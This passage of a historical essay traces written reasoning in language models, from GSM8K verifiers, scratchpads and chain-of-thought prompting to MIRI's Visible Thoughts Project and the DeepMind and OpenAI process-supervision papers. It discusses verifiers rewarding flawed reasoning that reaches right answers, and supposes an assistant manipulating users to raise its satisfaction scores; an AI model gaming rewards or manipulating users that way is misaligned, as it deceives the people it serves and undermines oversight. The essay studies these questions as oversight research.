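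Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, to give answers without any steps, and its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. This is their most important result for the history of visible reasoning, but they gave it two sentences in their methods section and treated it as practical advice about training the generator.

The verifier is a reward model trained with outcome supervision. It scored a solution after every token, but the training label for each score was whether the final answer was right, not whether the step was. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI point out that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, so the verifier learned to give those high scores too. They also found that having more solutions to choose from helped only up to about 400 per problem. After that, the search increasingly turned up wrong solutions that the verifier scored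 highly. Ought warned of this kind of failure in April 2022, six months after the OpenAI team had measured a small case of it and discussed it as a limit on test scores.

### Scratchpads

Maxwell Nye, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology student visiting Google Research, and his colleagues there found a related weakness in Google's models, which could write short computer programs but often could not predict what those programs would do when run. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributed this to the transformer's fixed number of layers. Other researchers had designed architectures that could spend longer on harder inputs. Nye and colleagues kept the ordinary transformer and changed the task, letting the model write whatever intermediate text it needed in a scratchpad.

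To teach addition, they wrote out the method that children learn at school and trained the model to reproduce it. For 48 + 37, a training example in their style would contain these lines:

- 4 8 + 3 7, carry 0
- 4 + 3, result so far 5, carry 1
- nothing left to add, result so far 8 5, carry 0
- answer 8 5

They trained models of up to a billion parameters on sums with one to eight digits. Beyond a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned the task, while models without one failed even at the largest size. On sums with nine or ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, and those with one improved steadily with size.

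Nye and colleagues also tested two harder tasks, with fine-tuning and with few-shot prompts:

| Task | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, few-shot | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Predicting what simple generated programs return, few-shot | 11% | 26.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5 percent figure depends on a change in the scoring. The model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name, and under the original rule it would have scored roughly zero. On human-written programs, the scratchpad at first lowered accuracy. After training on 374 tasks, the model got 5 percent of outputs right with a scratchpad and 10 percent without one. The method did better once the team added more training data, including programs generated by the model.

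### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to train models to write out their steps. Its introduction presents the method as a combination of two ideas, written steps and few-shot prompting. Ling and Cobbe had shown that written steps help with arithmetic, but good solutions were costly to collect in large numbers. Few-shot prompting needed hardly any examples but worked badly on problems that take reasoning. Wei and colleagues therefore put the steps into the examples in the prompt. They worked at Google Research, and one of them, Maarten Bosma, had also worked on scratchpads. Jason Wei, the lead author, later worked on o1 at OpenAI.

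This is a shortened version of the illustration in their paper, with one example in place of eight:

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved example: problem | Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Solved example: solution | 11 | He had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. |
| New problem | A canteen has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are left? | The same |
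| What the model wrote | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. |

The model is the same in both columns, and nobody has trained it on such problems. It continues the text, following the pattern of the example.

Eight handwritten examples raised the GSM8K score of Google's largest model, PaLM 540B, from about 18 to about 57 percent. The previous record was 55 percent, set by Cobbe's system, which combined GPT-3 with a verifier. PaLM had three times as many parameters, so its two-point lead means little. But Cobbe's system was trained on thousands of solved problems, while PaLM needed only a few paragraphs of text in its prompt.

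The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Performance on single-step problems improved little or not at all.

Wei and colleagues then tested why the steps helped, using PaLM and another Google model, LaMDA. To check whether the models simply benefited from having more tokens in which to compute, they prompted them to write a row of dots before the answer. Scores stayed about the same as with no steps. To check whether the steps merely helped the models retrieve relevant knowledge, they used examples that put the reasoning after the answer, which did not help either. The models did better when they wrote the steps in words before the answer. The test with dots does not rule out hidden computation in general, because Pfau and colleagues showed in *Let's Think Dot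 by Dot* (2024) that transformers can use such filler with the right training.

The team also read samples of LaMDA's written reasoning on GSM8K problems. In 50 cases where the model had answered correctly, the reasoning was correct in all but two, which had reached the right number by coincidence. In 50 cases where it had answered incorrectly, a little under half of the chains were nearly right, with a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step. These results show that the text was useful for finding mistakes, but not that it faithfully described how the model reached its answers.

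### Training on rationales that worked, and doing without examples

Two more papers from 2022 reduced the need for human-written steps in different ways. Zelikman and colleagues, in *STaR*, had a model produce its own training data:

1. Show the model a few solved examples and have it write a rationale and an answer for each question in a large dataset.
2. Keep the rationales that lead to the right answer.
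3. Where the answer is wrong, give the model the right one as a hint and have it try again, and keep the new rationale if it arrives there.
4. Fine-tune the model on everything kept, and repeat.

On a test of common sense, the result was comparable to fine-tuning a model 30 times larger to give answers directly. Nobody grades the steps in this loop. A rationale enters the training data because its final answer is correct, as in the outcome supervision that Ought argued against. The third step, which Zelikman and colleagues called "rationalization", trains the model to justify an answer it has already received. This choice suggests that faithful reasoning was not their main concern.

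Reinforcing reasoning that leads to right answers later became central to reasoning models. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that models trained on automatically checkable problems develop strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), removed the worked examples from chain-of-thought prompts. Their method, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. After the model writes its reasoning, they add that reasoning to a second prompt to get only the final answer. The method raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Prompting with eight worked examples was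 still more accurate on GSM8K, at 48.7 percent.

Some of Kojima and colleagues' other gains depended on how they worded the prompts. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score appears to rise from 12.7 percent without steps to 54.8 percent with them. But when both prompts ended with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 percent without steps and 52.3 percent with them. The arithmetic gains remained after this change.

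The instruction did not always work, even in arithmetic. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) tried two such prompts on plain addition with a version of GPT-3, and neither worked. Detailed scratchpad examples didn't help with sums in the usual format, which the model already handled well. When the researchers put commas between the digits, accuracy with ordinary few-shot prompting fell sharply, and the scratchpad helped a great deal. Much of the improvement came from writing down the carried digits. This fits the working-memory account of written steps better than the idea that a particular phrase unlocks reasoning.

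### Who was first

In April 2026, *The Atlantic* published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'" by staff writer Alex Reisner. Reisner says on his website that the article shows the AI industry is "just copying a trick" from 2020. According to *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara Translate's condensed version of the article, Robertson presented his work in September 2020 without knowing that he had contributed to something important, and now remembers little of it.

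The players' posts date from July 2020, about 18 months before Wei and colleagues at Google released their paper in January 2022. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* misdates both, placing the players' discovery in 2022 and Google's paper in January 2024.

Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did* alleges that Wei and colleagues originally claimed to be the first to demonstrate the effect, and that Google quietly softened the wording after people produced the old posts. The article quotes a few words of the supposed claim but does not show the two versions together. It also wrongly dates Robertson's post to 2021 and credits Wei's team with telling models to "think step by step", which was Kojima's contribution. The accusation is therefore unproven. The introduction to the NeurIPS 2022 version of Wei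 and colleagues' paper makes no claim to be first, credits Ling and Cobbe with the idea of natural-language steps, and does not mention the players.

Academic surveys generally credit whoever named and tested a method. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) traces chain-of-thought prompting to Wei's paper. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) adds that Nye's team had tried intermediate computations earlier, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Nye's team with the scratchpad. The players ran no comparisons, so by that convention they get no credit. But the dated posts suggest that they were the first to get GPT-3 to do better by having it work through a problem in the prompt. They were not the first to have a neural network write out its steps in words, since Ling's team had done that three years earlier.

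People disagree about whether the players influenced the laboratories. Some who followed the episode believe they did. They have heard from several sources that the idea came from AI Dungeon, and they argue that laboratories began to fine-tune models on written reasoning only after the idea became widely known. Others argue that anyone who wants a model to do mathematics will try having it write out the steps, that people inside the laboratories had often discussed this, and that the technique became popular when models grew large enough to benefit.

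The papers fit the opposing view better. Cobbe's team was fine-tuning models on written solutions before Wei made the method famous, and had itself built on earlier datasets of word problems. Nye's team built on research into networks that learn algorithms. Wei's finding that small models gain nothing from the method helps explain why it spread when it did. Even Gwern, who did the most to document that the players came first, writes that academic groups "rediscovered" the technique, which implies that they found it independently. Researchers at OpenAI may still have learned of it from the players, since OpenAI supplied the model behind AI Dungeon. Cobbe and colleagues also wrote of language models' "internal monologues", but the phrase is too common to be more than weak evidence of borrowing.

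### The reasons the researchers gave

The introductions to the papers by Cobbe, Nye, Wei and Kojima do not mention dangers from advanced AI or the need to oversee it, and they cite no work by Ought, MIRI or Christiano. They start from tasks that models fail. Three of the papers do see some value in being able to read the steps:

| Paper | Main reason for written steps | Use of reading them |
|---|---|---|
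| Cobbe and colleagues | A richer and more general format than equations | People can interpret the solutions more easily |
| Nye and colleagues | More computation, a place to store results, fewer accumulating errors | Researchers can spot common errors and improve the format |
| Wei and colleagues | More computation for harder problems, without new training | An "interpretable window" for finding where reasoning went wrong |
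| Kojima and colleagues | Drawing out abilities without examples | None given in the introduction |

These researchers looked for errors in order to raise scores, though finding errors also matters to safety researchers. Nye's team used what it read in the scratchpads to revise their format. Wei's team listed interpretability second among four attractions of chain-of-thought prompting, but cautioned that fully characterising the computation behind an answer "remains an open question". Safety researchers would later spend years on that question.

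The closest thing to an alignment citation is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions, with alignment as a stated aim. Both Wei's and Kojima's teams cite it, but only to identify the models they tested. Such training could have mattered indirectly if models needed it to respond to an instruction like "Let's think step by step", but Kojima's results count against this. PaLM had no such training, and its score on GSM8K rose from 12.5 to 43 percent with the same instruction.

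If alignment ideas did reach these authors, they most likely did so at OpenAI. Its staff had taken part in Ought's experiments, and one of Cobbe's co-authors, Jacob Hilton, also worked on WebGPT, the browsing model that Ought later used as an example. The best-known arguments for visible reasoning came too late to have been the source. Ought published its argument for supervising process three months after Wei's paper, and MIRI announced a project to collect written reasoning in the same week as the scratchpad paper.

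Several groups arrived at written reasoning because it produced more right answers, so safety advocacy was not necessary for that design decision. Robertson's vocabulary shows that alignment ideas reached people experimenting with GPT-3, but there is no sign that the ideas spread from them to the researchers at Google and OpenAI. When those researchers selected or rewarded reasoning steps, in GSM8K's verifiers and in STaR, they judged the steps by the final answer, the opposite of what Ought recommended.

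## MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, the same week that Nye's team at Google released its scratchpad paper, MIRI offered $1.2 million in prizes for stories in the style of AI Dungeon in which the author writes out their thoughts before each passage. MIRI planned to use these stories to train a language model to write such thoughts itself and then build the story from them. It hoped this would make models easier to understand, and added that the training might also make them more capable, "though this is not the goal".

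### One step of a story

In AI Dungeon the language model acts as the dungeon master, who tells the player what happens next. MIRI asked people to write both parts, alone or in pairs, and to record what the dungeon master was thinking. The system's operators would see the thoughts, but players would not.

MIRI's example begins at a magical academy. The main character, whom the thoughts call Prota, is a new student on the way to breakfast with a roommate, Lior, when they hear a distant shout. The player has Prota ask what it was. The dungeon master now has to write Lior's answer, and first puts down these thoughts, slightly condensed here:

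- Lior arrived earlier and had the tour. He will have met the other students and will know who is shouting.
- (The shout is meant to introduce the premise of the story.)
- The shout comes from Morven, a first-year student who has just discovered a zombie.
- [Morven is a Fire mage. Morven is aggressive.]
- Morven will attack the zombie with fire, where Prota and Lior cannot see it.
- Lior recognises Morven's voice but does not know about the zombie. He will worry about a fire and will speak honestly, because he is on good terms with Prota.

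The player then sees a passage in which Lior says it sounded like Morven, a Fire mage, and hopes "they aren't about to set the Academy on fire". The player wonders whether to go and look. The dungeon master notes that Prota is talking to Lior and restates the player's words as part of the story, which completes the step.

Lior's line follows closely from the thoughts. He can name Morven because he had the tour, and he worries about fire rather than zombies because of what he does and does not know. An operator who reads the thoughts also learns that a zombie is coming before the player does. If the operator changed "Fire mage" to "Water mage", a model that really used its thoughts should have Lior worry about a flood.

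The punctuation marks different kinds of thought. Plain text is for reasoning inside the fictional world, and parentheses are for reasoning about the story as a story. MIRI's guide for writers called these Watsonian and Doylist, after the narrator and the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Watson would say that they met the thief in an alley because he was on his way back from the pub, while Doyle would say that his characters were stuck and needed a clue. Square brackets hold facts to remember later, and writers could use braces when the dungeon master notices that the story can't continue as it is and backtracks.

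The thoughts did not have to account for everything in the passage. In another of the guide's examples, the dungeon master decides only that a magical creature will appear, and it becomes a centaur in the passage. The two people who wrote MIRI's sample run checked that the thoughts contained enough by taking turns, so that neither wrote both a thought and the passage based on it. They noticed at once when a thought gave the other person too little to work from.

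### Thirty million words

MIRI estimated that each step would average about 250 words of thought, plus 50 words for the passage the player sees and up to 20 for the player's action. A run of 1,000 steps would therefore be about 300,000 words long and take a skilled author two months. MIRI guessed that it needed about 100 runs, which would total 30 million words and take about 20 years of work.

It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs that met its standard, and $1 million for the next hundred. The total of $1.2 million was equal to more than a fifth of what MIRI spent in 2022, which was $5.4 million according to its *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024). The $1 million prize works out at $10,000 a run, or about 3.3 cents a word, which was not generous for individual writers. One reader of the announcement pointed out that most publications pay 6 to 10 cents a word for fiction that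 does more for a writer's career.

The length of the runs also drew criticism. A researcher from EleutherAI objected that language models could then take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly five of MIRI's steps. The researcher argued that many short, varied stories would make better training data than a few very long ones, and would be easier to commission because far more people can write 60 pages than 600. MIRI replied that a long story is easier to write per step, because the author can keep developing one premise, but that it would happily pay for shorter stories in proportion to their length.

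### The planned training

MIRI wanted to retrain a large existing model, such as GPT-3, in two modes. Let h be the recent part of the story, including earlier thoughts; t the author's next thought; and x the next passage for the player.

1. One mode reads h and predicts t. Training reduces −log p(t | h).
2. The other mode reads h and t and predicts x. Training reduces −log p(x | h, t).

Both quantities are log losses, which are small when the model gave a high probability to what the author wrote. By the rules of probability they add up to −log p(t, x | h), so the plan amounts to training a model to continue these stories as their authors did, always writing the thoughts first. The model would learn to reason by imitating people, and nothing in the plan rewards a good result. The models in STaR, a few months later, learned from whichever of their own rationales had led to the right answer,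 but a story has no right answer to check.

MIRI named three signs of success. An untrained observer who read the thoughts should be able to predict how the story would develop in the short term. The observer should sometimes be able to explain why something had happened. Anyone who disliked the story should be able to change it in a controllable way by editing the thoughts. The first sign is close to what researchers now call monitorability, and the last tests whether the thoughts affect the output, which is part of faithfulness.

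Several readers doubted that the training would produce faithful thoughts. One wrote that the model could predict the thoughts and the story through unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would reveal nothing about how it wrote the story. The same reader contrasted this with Ought's designs, in which the rest of the computation depends on the intermediate text. The objection is serious because the second mode receives h as well as t, so training gives the model little reason to use the thought wherever it can guess the next passage from the story so far. Others replied that editing the thoughts was meant to detect this. Editing would expose a model that ignored its thoughts, but not one that also relied on considerations it never wrote down.

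Another reader suggested a cheaper trial before anyone paid authors for thousands of pages. It would use worked solutions to simple mathematics, such as long division, which computers can generate in any quantity. Nye's team had just done much the same with addition.

### Why MIRI tried it, and why it went public

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the announcement. He noted that many alignment proposals assume people will be able to read an AI's thoughts, for example well enough to detect early signs of deception. He had little hope in such plans, for reasons he did not list, and did not present the project as a solution to alignment. But he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wanted evidence about how far current systems could be made to think through readable intermediate steps. Stories seemed suitable because models were already good at writing English paragraphs and an introspective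 author can explain why a scene goes the way it does.

Soares called the project less ambitious than Circuits, a research programme led by Chris Olah that examines the inner workings of neural networks directly. MIRI's project would leave the network as opaque as before and only have it produce readable text along the way.

He also thought the project might have a capabilities externality, meaning a gain in general AI ability that results from safety research. A model trained on the runs might tell more coherent stories and keep its fictional world more consistent. If the habit of writing thoughts worked, it might spread to other tasks, and Soares observed that it would have to spread to help align artificial general intelligence (AGI). The safety benefit and the risk therefore both depended on the method working beyond storytelling.

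MIRI's policy for such cases was to go ahead only if the benefits for alignment outweighed the likely boost to capabilities, and to try the work privately before doing it in public. It tried the work privately in mid-2021, but progress was too slow. Soares gave this as one reason for going public. His other reasons were that people elsewhere were publishing related explorations and results, and that he expected the capability gains to be relatively modest.

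The second of these reasons holds up best. AI Dungeon players had posted their step-by-step prompts a year before the private attempt, and Cobbe's team at OpenAI had published its written solutions a month before the announcement, so MIRI's silence would have held back very little. The estimate of modest gains may have been fair for a collection of fantasy stories, but it was far too low for written reasoning in general. In 2022, Wei's team at Google used written steps to roughly triple PaLM's score on school mathematics. MIRI's caution also made it much harder to claim influence later, because an announcement in mid-2021 would have come before both GSM8K and the scratchpad paper.

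Soares also hoped to recruit people through the public appeal. He thought MIRI had too few leaders who could carry out one of Yudkowsky's ideas without constant supervision. The $1 million was meant for whoever could organise a pool of writers, and he told readers that anyone good at this could expect a job offer.

### What MIRI received and what it paid

In January 2022 MIRI announced a successful partial run of 266 steps, whose writers earned $5,320 at $20 a step. MIRI told the US tax authorities that it "expanded" the project that year, according to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which reproduces parts of the filing.

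Over time the prize competition became more like freelance work. MIRI looked for writers in places such as the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, where *Open Thread 262* advertised $100 for a good first attempt. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and set a rate of $10 a step for all new runs. Under the later procedure described in MIRI's guide, an applicant received $100 for a sample of six to eight steps, then $50 for five more with detailed feedback, and could then get a contract. MIRI stopped recruiting writers on 12 October 2023.

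MIRI's guide gives the project's end date as 31 May 2023, while its announcement gives 31 May 2024. The earlier date must be an error, because the same guide includes an October 2023 notice suspending recruitment. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), dated 14 May, also announces the closure as news and thanks the writers and support staff for two and a half years of work.

The newsletter gives neither the number of finished runs nor the total paid for them. The audited accounts don't show the total either, because their figures for research contract services cover all of MIRI's research contractors. MIRI spent $932,271 on these services in 2023 and, according to its *Financial Statements* (2025), $481,920 in 2024. The drop may be unrelated to the closure.

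MIRI said it closed the project because it had not obtained the new type of dataset it wanted, and the bounty had not attracted someone who could build an organisation to produce it. Meanwhile the field had moved on, and data that would have been useful in 2022 might not be if it "would only become available 2+ years later". One change since 2021 was that getting a model to write out its reasoning no longer required 30 million words, since Wei's team had done it with eight examples in a prompt. That did not answer MIRI's question about whether the written thoughts control the output, but researchers could now study the question on existing models.

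MIRI did not report training any model on the runs. Its remark about when the data would become available suggests that the dataset was still incomplete in 2024, so the full experiment almost certainly never happened. Someone may have tried a small version, which would have required little effort because the EleutherAI researcher had offered to train the models for free.

The nearest published counterpart is *Thought Cloning* (2023), which describes an agent with two components. One generates a thought from the agent's mission, observations and earlier thoughts, and the other uses that thought to choose an action. Both learn by imitating recorded examples, much as in MIRI's two modes. The researchers compared this agent with versions that did not learn from the thoughts, and concluded that the thought data were important to its performance. This supports Soares's guess that such training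 could raise capabilities. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, though, because splitting an agent into a part that thinks and a part that acts is a fairly obvious idea.

No major AI laboratory is known to have cited the project. Laboratories had begun to use written reasoning before the project was announced and continued without MIRI's data, so it very probably had no effect on their decision to use it. The later reasoning models were also produced mostly by reinforcement learning, whereas the project's most distinctive feature was a large body of thoughts written by people for models to imitate.

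## The process-supervision papers at DeepMind and OpenAI

Unlike MIRI's project, Ought's argument can be traced in the major laboratories' publications. Within fourteen months of Ought's April 2022 post on supervising process, researchers at DeepMind and then at OpenAI each published a paper that cited the post and reported experiments comparing feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on answers.

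### How the argument reached the laboratories

The main link was Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind, whom Ought had thanked in its post, along with Christiano, for relevant discussions. In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which they called the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. Their introduction cites Ought's post for the worry that a model trained only to get good results may use strategies that people find hard to understand. They cite the post again, along with "informal discussion", as earlier sources of the process-versus-outcome framing.

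The OpenAI paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, followed in May 2023. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) took the terms "process supervision" and "outcome supervision" from Uesato's team. They cite Ought directly for the claim that rewarding good reasoning is safer than using results as a stand-in for good behaviour. They also thank Uesato and Francis Song, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, for feedback and discussions.

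These citations make Ought look more central than it probably was. In 2020, Uesato had published work at DeepMind on a closely related problem, how to train agents that gain nothing by tampering with their feedback. His co-author Geoffrey Irving had written a well-known safety proposal with Christiano in 2018. At OpenAI, Lightman's co-author Jan Leike led the alignment team and had worked with Christiano on learning from human preferences. These people could have encountered the argument without Ought, but the post stated it publicly, where others could cite it.

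### DeepMind's comparison

Uesato and colleagues used a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that Cobbe's team at OpenAI had released a year earlier. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the system gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one written step is wrong.

"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" justifies its second measure, reasoning errors in solutions with correct final answers, on safety grounds. Anyone with an answer key can filter out wrong answers, so the errors that matter most are the ones this check misses. In one example, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

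For the process-based method, they fine-tuned the model on GSM8K's human-written solutions to teach it to imitate every step. For the outcome-based method, they used the loop from STaR, in which a model writes its own solutions and learns from those that reach the right answer. This requires only the final answer to each problem, which is one to four tokens long, rather than a full solution of hundreds of tokens. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose the most common answer.

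The model trained with process feedback got 22.3 percent of answers wrong, almost the same as the 23.5 percent for the model trained with outcome feedback. But when their answers were right, the outcome-trained model's reasoning was faulty in 19.8 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for the process-trained model, which learned by imitating people.

The team then added reward models to choose among the 96 solutions. One was trained on outcomes, like Cobbe's verifier. For the other, annotators read solutions the model had written and marked the first major mistake in each, which gave 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions. In some runs, the team also used the reward model as the signal for further training.

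| How the model learned to write solutions | Reward model | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Repeating its own solutions that got the right answer | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Repeating its own solutions that got the right answer | Outcome-trained | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, then training on reward-model scores | Step-trained | 12.9% | 3.8% |
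| Imitating human solutions, then training on reward-model scores | Outcome-trained | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| A few examples, then training on reward-model scores | Outcome-trained | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The team emphasises the comparison between 3.8 percent, the best result for process feedback, and 12.4 percent, the best result for training directly on whether answers were right. The last two rows complicate this comparison, because a reward model trained only on final answers did about as well as one trained on human judgements of steps, even for a model that had never been trained to imitate GSM8K's human solutions.

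To find out why, Uesato and colleagues compared the outcome-trained reward model's predictions with both sets of labels. The predictions matched human judgements of steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcome labels the model was trained to predict only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that a network can learn to recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare. The reward model therefore gave something close to process feedback without being trained on step labels.

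The trace-error figures are also rough. They come from 200 problems per system, and the annotators often disagreed about subtle mistakes. If an error counts only when both annotators saw it, the 3.8 and 12.4 percent become 0.5 and 2.1 percent. If it counts when either annotator saw it, they become 7.1 and 22.8 percent. The outcome-trained system does worse by either standard, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

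The team concluded that outcome feedback is enough to get correct answers, and is cheaper, but that getting sound reasoning as well takes either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They warned against applying this result outside mathematics. In mathematics, bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards good steps. But an assistant trained to maximise users' satisfaction could do well by manipulating them into preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judged each of its actions separately, the assistant might still manipulate users, but it would not be rewarded for their later satisfaction.

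They also distinguished written reasoning from process supervision more clearly than many later writers did. Every system in their experiment wrote out its steps, including the ones trained only on final answers. They wrote that these steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, since most of that may take place in the network's activations.

### How a reward model scores steps

A step-trained reward model is a language model that takes a problem and a partial solution and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Developers train it on solutions whose steps people have labelled. If the model gives a step a 60 percent chance of being correct but the labeller marked it as wrong, the loss on that step is −ln(1 − 0.6), or about 0.92. Training adjusts the network to reduce such losses. If the model later gives the same step a 20 percent chance, the loss falls to −ln(1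 − 0.2), or about 0.22.

To compare whole solutions, the developers have to turn several step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that step i is correct, and the product is an estimate of the probability that every step is. One of the problems their labellers saw asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Here are two possible solutions, with invented scores:

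| | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 |
| Step 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.20 |
| Step 3 | so x = 14 | 0.97 | so x = 7 | 0.90 |
| Product | | 0.90 | | 0.18 |

Solution B goes wrong in step 2, where the 7 should have been doubled. Step 3 follows correctly from that mistake and gets a high score, but the product stays low. An average would give B a score of 0.69, which is far too high for a solution with a fatal error. Taking the lowest step score would also work, giving A 0.95 and B 0.20. In OpenAI's tests, the choice between product and minimum changed the result by less than one percentage point. The product is slightly unfair to long solutions, because ten steps that each score 0.97 multiply to 0.74, while three multiply to 0.91.

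An outcome-trained reward model would learn from solution B only that the answer 7 is wrong. It would need many other examples to learn that step 1 was correct and step 2 was not.

### OpenAI's comparison

Lightman and colleagues moved to models built on GPT-4 and to MATH, a dataset of harder problems than those in GSM8K. They trained one model to write solutions with each step on its own line, then kept it fixed and compared only the reward models that choose among its solutions.

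OpenAI's labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. OpenAI publicly released the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Most of the labels are for solutions that the researchers selected for being convincing but wrong. They periodically trained a new reward model on the labels collected so far, used it to score new solutions, and sent labellers the high-scoring ones with wrong answers. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them was likely to improve it. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. Labellers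 stopped at the first mistake. Without an answer key, finding that mistake takes about as much work as deciding whether the whole solution is right.

For the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the step-trained reward model picked one per problem. Its pick was correct 78.2 percent of the time. The step-trained model beat both an outcome-trained reward model and a simple vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest problems, the outcome-trained model did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score above the correct ones. Cobbe's team had found the same weakness in its verifiers. The step-trained model did not have this problem on the same solutions.

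The process-trained model also did better on questions from recent science and mathematics exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, it chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-trained model and 61.3 percent for voting.

This comparison of the two kinds of feedback was not yet fair, because the reward models had been trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with small models trained using about 200 times less computing power. They used the large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers, and trained the small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Part of the advantage over ordinary answer-checking came from solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which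 an answer key marks as correct. But step labels still gave better results when the large model graded whole solutions and rejected the badly reasoned ones. This result depends on the large model being a good substitute for people, and it made mistakes. In a problem about two people swapping coloured balls, it accepted a count of 5 favourable outcomes where there are 10.

### Why the papers disagree about performance

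Uesato's team found that step feedback and outcome feedback produce about equally many right answers, while Lightman's team found that step feedback produces more. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of feedback, since they had about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind. In their small-scale results, a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback pulled ahead only as the number of labels grew. Those results also suggest that this advantage does not require a model as large as GPT-4.

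The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. Most of a model's solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning where a solution failed is much more useful than learning only that it failed. On GSM8K, an outcome-trained reward model agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to recognize sound steps from outcomes alone, which left little for the step labels to add.

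The papers also compared different things. DeepMind's figures of 22.3 and 23.5 percent compare two ways of training the model that writes the solutions. OpenAI made no such comparison. It briefly fine-tuned its solution-writing model on solutions that had reached the right answer, which is a form of outcome feedback, but only to teach it the step-by-step format. DeepMind's closest match to OpenAI's test is its comparison of reward models for the system that imitated human solutions. That system got 14.1 percent of answers wrong with the step-trained reward model and 14.8 percent with the outcome-trained one, a small difference in favour of step feedback.

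The two papers differ on which method needed less data. Uesato and colleagues say outcome feedback needed less, because one short answer replaces a full written solution. Lightman and colleagues describe Uesato's paper as finding that process supervision needed less. Both descriptions are defensible, since DeepMind's step-trained reward model used human labels on only 1,560 solutions, while the outcome-trained one learned from 96 automatically graded solutions to each problem.

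### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up when they choose a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argue that any such tax discourages developers from using safety methods, because they are under pressure to release the most capable model they can. They consider process supervision safer because it rewards the model's reasoning directly and encourages reasoning that people can follow. Since process supervision also solved more problems, they conclude that it has a "negative alignment tax", and that developers may adopt it for its performance and get the safety benefit as well.

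OpenAI now had close to the kind of result Ought had hoped for. Ought had suggested that impressive results from process-based feedback might shift the laboratories' preference away from outcome-based methods.

OpenAI's experiment supports only the performance half of the argument. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. Unlike DeepMind, they did not count faulty steps behind right answers. They also did not test whether step feedback prevents misbehaviour. For the safety half, they relied on Uesato's findings and on arguments like Ought's.

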